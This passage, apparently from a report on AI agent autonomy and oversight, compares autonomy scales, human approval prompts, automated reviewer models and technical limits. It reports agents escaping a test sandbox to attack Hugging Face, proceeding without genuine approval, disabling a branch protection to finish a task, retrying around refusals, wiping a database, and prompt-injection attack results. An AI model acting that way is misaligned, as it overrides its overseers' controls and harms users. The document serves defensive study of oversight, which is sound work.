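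Some changes in autonomy level are deliberate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 products, using public documents and demonstrations rather than experiments. Its website (AI Agent Index, 2025) puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Business agents are at levels 1 to 2 while a company designs them and levels 3 to 5 once it deploys them, so the people who build an agent work with it at a lower level of autonomy than the customers who later deal with it.

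Agents at the same level can also pose very different risks. Reavis contrasts an agent that takes easily reversed actions with one at the same level that handles financial transactions, and proposes a grid of levels against powers. For payments, level 1 on his scale would require approval of each transaction, level 2 would limit batches, and level 3 would limit amounts and payees. He leaves open whether any AI should have level 4 autonomy over money. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's level from its powers in its rules, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action but not to complete it alone.

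Finally, the numbers on different scales do not match. In its original form, the small firm's invoice agent reads the mailbox by itself and asks the bookkeeper before each payment. Under the published definitions, its ratings would be roughly as follows.

| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 4 | The user only approves consequential actions |
| Reavis, 0 to 5 | 1 for payments | Every transaction needs approval |
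| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0 to A.5 | A.3 | It works mostly alone but needs input on critical decisions |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, A0 to A4 | A2 | Consequential actions wait for approval |
| Zhang and colleagues, L1 to L3 | L2 | It can act through tools, but not as part of a group of agents |

A company policy that allows "agents up to level 2" would therefore permit this agent on one scale and forbid it on another. Converting between scales is also difficult. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to Feng's level 2, but the invoice agent seems to meet the definitions of both A.3 and level 4.

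Most of these scales also don't cover an agent that finds its own tasks. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but a dot may start on a refund that nobody requested and ask for approval only before the last step. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) addresses this by listing the power to start a task separately from the powers to carry it out and to break it into parts.

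### The argument over fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should not build agents at the highest level of autonomy. Its scale ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, which tools to use, and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

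Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, change as autonomy rises. For some values, both can increase, since a more autonomous agent can be more helpful but can also make more mistakes for people to clean up. For privacy, safety and security, they found that the risk grows. Below the top level, developers decide which code the agent can use and can block, for example, all contact with outsiders. At the top level, the agent can write its own code and may find a way round the block. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They see no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset such risks, and prefer agents that leave people some control.

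Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error, and that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues say people should keep some control over such a system too. Feng and colleagues defend level 5 in two narrower cases, when the work is so complex that human involvement would make the result worse, or when the agent runs in a closed environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy unless an agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want.

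The case for closed environments looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face. The argument from complexity is better, but it only supports asking the user less often. Feng's level 5 combines an agent that never asks with a user who can only switch it off. An agent could work for days without asking a question and still accept corrections, and none of these arguments justifies removing the user's ability to make them.

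Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. If full autonomy requires only writing and running new code, Codex and Claude Code already qualify. A coding agent in a secure sandbox does not qualify if the agent must also be able to go beyond its constraints. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares many published scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the AI Agent Index reports browser agents reaching level 5. Reavis reserves his top level for agents that set their own goals, and considers it a subject for research, not something for companies to deploy. A ban would be clearer if it named what worries Mitchell and colleagues most, an agent's ability to get past the limits people set for it.

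### Choosing a level for each action

One agent can work at several levels of autonomy, so it makes sense to assign a level to each action rather than to the whole agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing, for each class of task, the level that balances expected harm against the burden of review.

Asking the user to approve a payment is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the share of the agent's payments that are wrong, d is the share of those errors the user would catch when asked, L is the loss in dollars from each wrong payment, and c is the cost in dollars of the user's time for each check. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the user catches half of the errors, and each check takes half a minute of time worth $20 an hour, asking is worthwhile when a wrong payment would lose more than about $33.

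If the user catches only one error in ten, the break-even point rises to about $167, because asking this user is a poor safeguard. A $150 payment is still just as risky, so the agent needs a spending cap or some other limit.

The calculation is less useful when a loss is permanent or falls on someone else, because the person choosing the level may not count it. The table below is therefore based on whether anyone can undo the action, how large the loss could be and who would bear it. It applies Feng's roles to individual actions by one person's agent. At level 1 the user performs the action. At level 2 the agent prepares it, and the user edits and completes it. At level 3 the agent asks for directions and then acts. At level 4 it acts once the user approves, and at level 5 it acts and keeps a record. Unlike Feng's observer, the user here can step in at any time.

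| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible loss | Who bears it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and sort mail | Yes | Small, if nothing can leave the mailbox | User and correspondents | 5 |
| Reply to a known contact | No, but a correction often helps | Small to moderate | User and contact | 4 |
| Write to a new contact | No | Moderate | Mainly the user | 2 |
| Pay up to $30 to a familiar shop | Often, through a refund | $100 a month, with a cap | User | 5 |
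| Make a larger payment or pay someone new | Often not | Up to the whole balance | User | 2 |
| Edit a test branch | Yes | Small | User | 5 |
| Change a live system | Sometimes | Large | Customers as well as the user | 4, or 1 for deletions |

An agent can read and sort mail at level 5 because the user can move a misfiled message back. However, the agent must not be able to load remote images or open links while it reads, since either could send private data to an outside server.

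A reply to a known contact cannot be unsent, but the two people can usually sort out a misunderstanding. Level 4 only requires the user to glance at the draft, and it also protects the contact, whose own agent may trust anything from this address. The user could later allow level 5 for a fixed type of reply, such as accepting a meeting time.

When a contact is new, the user should check the address and decide what to reveal. The man whose Muse agent arranged a pickup at his home would have known about the visit if he had completed the message himself.

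Small payments to a familiar shop fall below the break-even point of $33. The monthly cap matters as much as the $30 limit because an attacker can split a large theft into small payments. If the agent has just read a stranger's email, these payments should drop to level 4, since the session then has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

For a large payment or a new payee, the agent can fill in the form. The user should call the payee on a phone number the user already had, confirm the account number, and then pay through the bank's own application. A yes or no button would be quicker, but a forged invoice can look correct on an approval screen.

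A test branch is a separate copy of a program's code where changes do not affect the version people are using. An agent can work there at level 5 because version history restores anything it spoils, as long as the test environment holds no keys to live systems.

A change to a live system can harm customers who never agreed to the risk. Level 4 is acceptable if the change has passed its tests and the user can restore the previous version. Deleting live data or backups belongs at level 1 and should require a credential that the agent does not hold. This requirement would have prevented the agent in Cursor from wiping a company's database and its backups in one call.

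None of these levels means much if it exists only as a written rule. Reavis gives the example of an agent that is told to work only on development systems but also has access to live ones. He would also lower an agent's level automatically during a security incident and require more senior approval for higher levels. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn each level for a class of tasks by meeting set targets in tests. An agent would lose the level automatically if a model upgrade worsened its results.

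### How much autonomy people grant

The largest public study of what users allow agents to do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It used data from late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Anthropic used Claude to classify the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

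The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the models' capability. This supports the view that autonomy is partly a choice separate from capability.

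Experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

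That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting only weakly support it. The most common reason was to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the main reasons listed. Experienced users may also have harder tasks, which need more input, and people who distrusted the agent may have quit long before their 750th session.

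In the wider sample, 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67 per cent of calls) than for the simplest (87 per cent), so people supervised least where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Only 0.8 per cent of calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, where changes are easier to undo than in most work, so an agent that mainly handles email and payments would have a higher share of irreversible calls.

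More recent figures show users handing over more control. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users agreed 97 per cent of the time. That month Anthropic made auto mode, which reviews actions automatically, the default for most individual and team plans. Many people never change a default, so for them the company now sets the level of autonomy. The scales based on the user's role don't describe this arrangement well, because the user is close to being an observer but an automated system still approves the actions.

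Companies keep more control over their own most important work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and is not fully autonomous in any measured part of it.

Anthropic argued in the February study that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company sells these agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is sound for actions such as sorting mail or editing a test branch. It is weaker for payments, because programmers can test code an agent has written before they release it, whereas the first sign of a payment to the wrong account may be a supplier asking for its money.

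## Approval by people and review by other models

An agent at level 4 works alone until it reaches a consequential action, and then waits for the user's approval. This protects the user only if the agent asks, the user understands and considers the request, and the agent then does what the user approved. Many products now give part of this review to a second AI model, which checks actions before they run.

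### From request to action

Suppose the small firm's invoice agent is about to pay the cleaning company $450 and needs the bookkeeper's approval. The model or the harness first has to recognise the payment as consequential. The harness then shows her the payment, ideally with the amount, the payee and the account number. If she approves, the harness makes exactly that payment.

An approval prompt may not appear if the harness relies on the model to request it, because the model may fail to identify an action that needs approval. This is more likely when the action doesn't look like a payment, as with a change to the account number in the billing script.

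An approval prompt may also describe the action badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. A hijacked agent could also describe a payment to a fraudster as a routine bill, so it is safer for the harness to build the prompt from the tool call than from the agent's own description.

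The bookkeeper may approve even an accurate prompt without reading it. A fingerprint check can confirm who approved a purchase, but not whether they read the prompt.

Finally, the action may change after approval. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) approved an action expecting one thing and then saw the agent do another. An agent could also edit a script after the user has agreed to run it, or a shop could raise its price before checkout. To prevent this, the harness can store the exact action and ask again if the payee, the amount or the contents of the file change. Broad approvals remove that protection because they cover actions the user hasn't seen yet. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

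To see how these failures add up, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and 90 per cent of the wrong ones trigger a prompt. One wrong action then goes ahead without the user seeing it. If the user refuses 60 per cent of the other nine, another 3.6 go ahead on average, for a total of 4.6. Showing the user all ten would reduce the total only to 4.0, while raising the refusal rate to 90 per cent would reduce it to 1.9. The 60 per cent is roughly what Yan (2026) measured in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* among people who had to approve or refuse every action, and the other inputs are made up.

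### How reliably models ask

OpenAI tested whether its models ask for confirmation when they operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmation. OpenAI doesn't define the score. If it is the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, Sol failed to ask before one in 50 financial transactions and about one in 14 general actions. The older GPT-5.2 scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, so Sol did no better. Without the number of test cases, we can't tell whether these small differences are due to chance.

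In ChatGPT, OpenAI puts the confirmation policy in the system message, which is part of the text the model reads, so the company can update the rules quickly and developers who build on its models can adapt them. But the policy can't stop an action if the model fails to follow a rule. Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent had the same weakness. If the harness enforces approval instead, the approval prompt appears even when the model has concluded that none is necessary.

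A harness can easily detect a call to the payment tool, but it can't easily detect whether an email gives away a secret, so enforced prompts would have to stop every email or none. The model can make that distinction, but not reliably, as Astra's data leaks in OpenAI's workplace tests showed. It therefore makes sense to enforce prompts for payments and deletions, and to use the model's judgement as an extra safeguard for messages.

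A model may also ask for approval and then continue without waiting for a person to answer, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI reports that in some of these cases, Astra's reasoning showed it had recognised the replies as automated messages. A harness that waits for a person to click to approve would not have accepted those messages as consent.

### How products ask for permission

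*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let users set their own rules for an agent, nearly all of them research proposals. Twelve reduced the work of writing rules, for example by accepting them in ordinary language or predicting them from context. Eleven gave the rules a precise formal meaning. Twelve enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement, so the same action always got the same answer. No system fully combined all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

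The paper also examined five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask the user for approval constantly or to let a model decide, with little explanation or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

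Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking when the setting was on. A draft is harmless until someone sends it, but the user had no way to make Claude ask every time, since the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". In Claude Cowork, a user who had let a session use a folder could not withdraw that permission within the application. These products change often, so some details may be out of date.

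Refusals can be ambiguous too. If a user refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent may try to delete the folder with a different command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

### Approval fatigue

Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figure is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their diligence. One interviewee called reading every request exhausting, and another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

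Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so the command didn't threaten anything they owned, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing these prompts with automated review. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because the setting was the same throughout.

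Yan's participants did much better. They worked outside the software industry and supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that overreached. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

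Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and had at most 18 prompts. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Overreach was also common, so participants had a reason to keep looking for it. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to how most people encounter a dangerous request.

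If the user catches only 13.6 per cent of wrong payments instead of half, the earlier break-even point for requesting approval rises from about $33 to about $123.

### Fewer prompts or a prompt every time

If people stop reading after 50 prompts, one remedy is to show them fewer. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, used logs of 52 real coding sessions to compare ways of asking for approval. Asking about individual actions would have interrupted 53.31 per cent of the 28,087 tool calls, or about 288 per session. Zhao's system lets the agent work freely on a separate copy of the files and asks mainly when the changes are about to reach the originals. That reduced the share to 1.12 per cent, or about six prompts per session. But each of those prompts can cover many changes, so the user has more to check at once.

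Users seem to engage more when they review a whole plan than when they review a single action. In Claude Code they reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of that difference probably comes from taste, since people may reject a plan because they'd prefer another approach. Timing also matters. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end.

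The best evidence for asking every time is Yan's comparison of three designs. In the first, participants approved every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and asked participants about the rest. In the third, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

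| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules worked worst, mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this design. Writing rules may have made participants feel already protected, but the experiment can't confirm this. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Yan found standing rules reliably worse than approving every action, but not reliably worse than the model's review.

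Whether an agent should ask about every action depends on how many prompts that would create. In the calculation with ten wrong actions, asking about everything would show the user all ten instead of nine. But if the extra prompts reduced the refusal rate from 60 per cent to below 54 per cent, more wrong actions would go through than before. An agent that makes a few purchases and writes to a few strangers each week can ask every time without tiring the user. A coding agent that would ask 288 times in a session can't, so it should ask only about serious actions. In the survey, 76.6 per cent of practitioners said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

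Employers can also test whether their reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer catches them. For instance, the firm could occasionally show its bookkeeper a fake request to pay the wrong account. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from.

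### How a second model reviews actions

In Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and edit certain files but can't normally reach the internet. To act outside the sandbox, it must request approval. With Auto-review switched on, the request goes to a separate model instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this model considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. If the model approves, the action runs. If it refuses, it gives the agent its reasons, and the agent must find a safer way or ask the user.

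The main reason to use a separate model for review is that the agent's training rewards finishing the task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge the proposed action.

In OpenAI's example from its own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't enlarge the sandbox. OpenAI's developer page *Auto-review* adds that requests to let Codex operate another application still go to the user.

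Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A model checks most other actions in two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second is a slower check in which the model reasons about any action the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

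After a refusal, auto mode tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried.

### Error rates and costs of automated review

The published error rates vary widely, partly because the tests contain very different actions.

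| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Invented cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Invented injection attacks of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
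| Auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The 17 per cent is the most relevant figure for ordinary overreach because it comes from real cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. All the figures except the last come from the companies that make the reviewers. The last comes from an outside stress test of 253 actions, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, in which auto mode also blocked 19.8 per cent of the acceptable actions. The test deliberately used tasks that were unclear about what the user had authorised, so 81 per cent is not a forecast for normal work.

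A reviewer can often recognise that an action is dangerous, but the hardest part of its job is deciding whether the user agreed to the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

Model reviewers do better than people who click through prompts. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone, so adding a tired person would have helped very little in this setting. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, which suits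 a model reviewer better than an ambiguous instruction such as the bookkeeper's "clear the old invoices", where only she knows what she meant.

In Yan's experiment, the reviewer model flagged all seven overreaching actions to participants, who still approved 46 per cent of them. Auto mode partly avoids this problem by blocking the action and letting the agent look for another way, so the user has fewer decisions to make.

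Automated review makes more difference for models that misbehave more often. Tenten, a website for developers, reports that in OpenAI's computer-use tests, Auto-review reduced unintended behaviour from 22.0 to 4.3 per cent for Sol, but only from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent for Astra. The pattern was similar in the injection test in which auto mode let no attacks through. Attacks on Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. Attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even without auto mode, so auto mode's perfect score is mostly due to the models' training.

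Every review also takes time and computing. Anthropic says its reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and in August 2026 it stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for them. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure. In the forum post *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, one customer said Auto-review accounted for far more of their 12,092 monthly turns than the models they had chosen, but this may not be typical.

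Any automated monitor can miss things, and neither company guarantees that its reviewer will catch every problem. Anthropic still recommends that a person check high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approval and review in dots

Dots can start work that nobody has requested, so OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them. The dots harness gives this policy higher priority than the Codex harness gives its own. The policy restricts dots from dealing with agents outside their ecosystem unless the user explicitly asks.

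Human testers posed as co-workers, online marketplaces and other agents, and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then revised the policy, which fixed these problems in the scenarios it retested, including one in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. The remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

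In an automated test, dots received 16,600 malicious emails designed to make them disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments, and none succeeded. In the records OpenAI inspected, dots commonly held back the risky action and notified or asked the user. A real user would then have to decide, and Yan's results suggest that many would approve the action.

It is unclear how much the special policy itself contributes. On OpenAI's harder workplace tests, severe misalignment was only slightly less common in the dots harness than in Codex, and the two differed in more than their policies.

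Dots also have a separate check, a version of Auto-review with extra instructions for their kind of work. To test it, OpenAI took records of its employees' dots and had Astra edit them so that an allowed action became a forbidden one, for example by deleting the words in which the user had permitted it. There were 30 of these cases in each of six categories. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer would refuse ordinary work. OpenAI reports that the reviewer did well overall, but slightly less well when authorisation was ambiguous. With 30 cases per category, a single miss changes the score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between categories mean little.

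Ambiguous authorisation may be more common for dots than for coding agents. When a programmer asks Codex to fix a bug, the reviewer can compare each action with that request. But if a dot notices a price cut and starts a refund claim by itself, the reviewer has no request to compare it with and has to rely on general rules and whatever the user has said before.

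## Technical limits on what an agent can do

People and reviewing models sometimes misjudge whether an action is right. A technical limit doesn't depend on their judgement. If the invoice agent's credentials can't delete the firm's backups, the backups survive even if an attacker hijacks the agent and the bookkeeper approves the deletion.

### Why the limit should sit outside the model

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object. James Anderson had described the component that does the checking, the reference monitor, in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It must run on every access, resist tampering by the programs it checks, and be small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against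 Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these ideas to compare recent defences for agents.

A rule written into the model's input meets none of Anderson's conditions. The model may overlook it, a stranger's text can override it, and nobody can verify how a large model will apply it in every case. A check in the harness or the outside service runs on the tool call after the model has written it, so an injected instruction can change what the agent requests but not what the check allows. Yet a review by Jha and colleagues of 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming found that most defences rely on a model's judgement.

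A check outside the model can still be incomplete, as Antigravity's unguarded command line showed. The best place for a check is usually the service that holds the data or the money, because all access to them goes through that service.

### Credentials and accounts

A token that lets an agent read one mail thread for half an hour is much less useful to an attacker than the owner's password. But at one action every five seconds, the agent could still take 360 actions in that time, and the service would accept every one within the token's scope. When one agent delegates work to another, Tallam's proposed architecture gives the second agent only some of the first one's permissions, each with an expiry time.

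Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an experimental draft from one company, points out that a signed token can't by itself enforce a budget shared by several copies of an agent, or make retries safe. Suppose a token allows a payment of $450, and the payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent tries again, the token is still valid, and the supplier receives $900. To prevent this, the payment service has to keep its own record of what the agent has already done with the token.

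An agent can also use a key without holding it. In Aegis OS, Zhao's system for coding agents, the agent sees only a placeholder. A program outside the sandbox inserts the real key as a request leaves, and only if the website, the type of request and the start of the address match the rule for that key. An agent tricked into printing its key would print the placeholder, but it could still misuse the service in any way the rule allows.

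With its own account, the firm's agent could have access to only the invoice mailbox. The records would show which actions were the agent's, and the bookkeeper could close the account without locking herself out. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* warns that when agents impersonate users or share their credentials, login data becomes the weakest point in security. But many consumer services offer only one login per person, so an agent that uses them has the same access as its owner. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer a "logged out" mode for tasks that need no account, such as comparing prices.

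### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on. It can stop a coding agent from reading private files elsewhere on the disk or installing software that remains after the task. It does much less for an agent that handles email and payments, because the mailbox and the bank account are outside the sandbox and the agent has permission to use them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible email. A sandbox can also have flaws, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

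Limiting the network destinations an agent can reach closes some of the remaining routes. The usual method is a list of approved websites, which fails if one of them stores whatever anyone sends it, as happened with Superhuman and Claude Cowork. Zhao's rules are narrower and can let an agent read from a site but not post to it. The Frontier Model Forum describes another check, which stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. An address containing stolen data would fail this check because it is new, but so would many harmless private links.

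### Email recipients and protected branches

In *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), Considus explains the limits of its connector between AI assistants and Proton Mail. In the middle setting, the assistant can file, label and draft mail but has no tool for sending it. In the full setting, the connector accepts recipients whose addresses it has seen in a From, To, Cc or Reply-To field and refuses any whose addresses appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't reach.

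This rule prevents the assistant from forwarding invoices to a new address when an email asks it to, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from sending them in a reply, because the stranger's own address is in the From field. A list of allowed recipients written by the user would prevent both, but the user would have to update it for every new contact. The connector also requires the assistant to mark a message as confirmed before sending it. Considus calls this a speed bump, because an assistant that an attacker had fully persuaded could add the mark itself.

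For code, the equivalent is a protected branch. The server that stores the program blocks changes to the main version until they meet set conditions, typically passing automatic tests and getting a person's approval. The agent can still work freely on its own branch. This stops an agent from releasing untested code to customers, but a reviewer can still approve a bad change. The agent's credentials must also not let it change the protection settings, because it may do so to finish its task, as Astra did with a similar safeguard in one of OpenAI's simulated tasks. Zhao's system separately guards files that are dangerous even before release, such as scripts that run automatically whenever a programmer builds the code.

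### Permissions for each task and each agent

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to refuse everything they haven't explicitly allowed. Many coding tools instead use a denylist, which blocks known dangers, such as deleting a whole disk, and allows everything else. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) compares the two approaches.

CapScope sets permissions before the agent reads any project file. A model is given only the user's request and the file names, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed limit on permissions and stores it outside the model's context. A coordinating agent then divides the work. One agent runs the tests, another edits the code, and a third runs the tests again. Each gets only part of the permissions that the limit allows.

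Suppose the test results contain a fake notice with instructions to replace a security key in the program with one the attacker knows. A denylist would allow the change because it is an ordinary edit to an ordinary file. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the notice can run tests but can't edit anything.

The researchers tested this on five small programs, each with one bug. They hid the injections in five kinds of places and ran every combination of program and place three times, for 75 runs under each set of permissions.

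| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The denylist made almost no difference. A policy written for the task helped somewhat, but it had to let every agent edit code because one of them needed to. Most of the improvement came with separate permissions for each agent. The model was no harder to fool under CapScope, since it attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs.

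The extra time came partly from those attempts. In 27 of the 34 runs, the model tried the forbidden action more than once. The median was 208 seconds, but five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean. A user who ended the session at the first suspicious refusal would avoid some of the delay, although the researchers didn't test this.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining attacks to permissions that were broader than the subtask required, and to injected text that influenced how the coordinating agent assigned work. Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs were due to a missing permission in the ceiling. The test used one inexpensive model and very small repairs, so larger jobs could have more such omissions. CapScope also needs a sandbox around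 it, because running a project's tests executes the project's code, which could do anything.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

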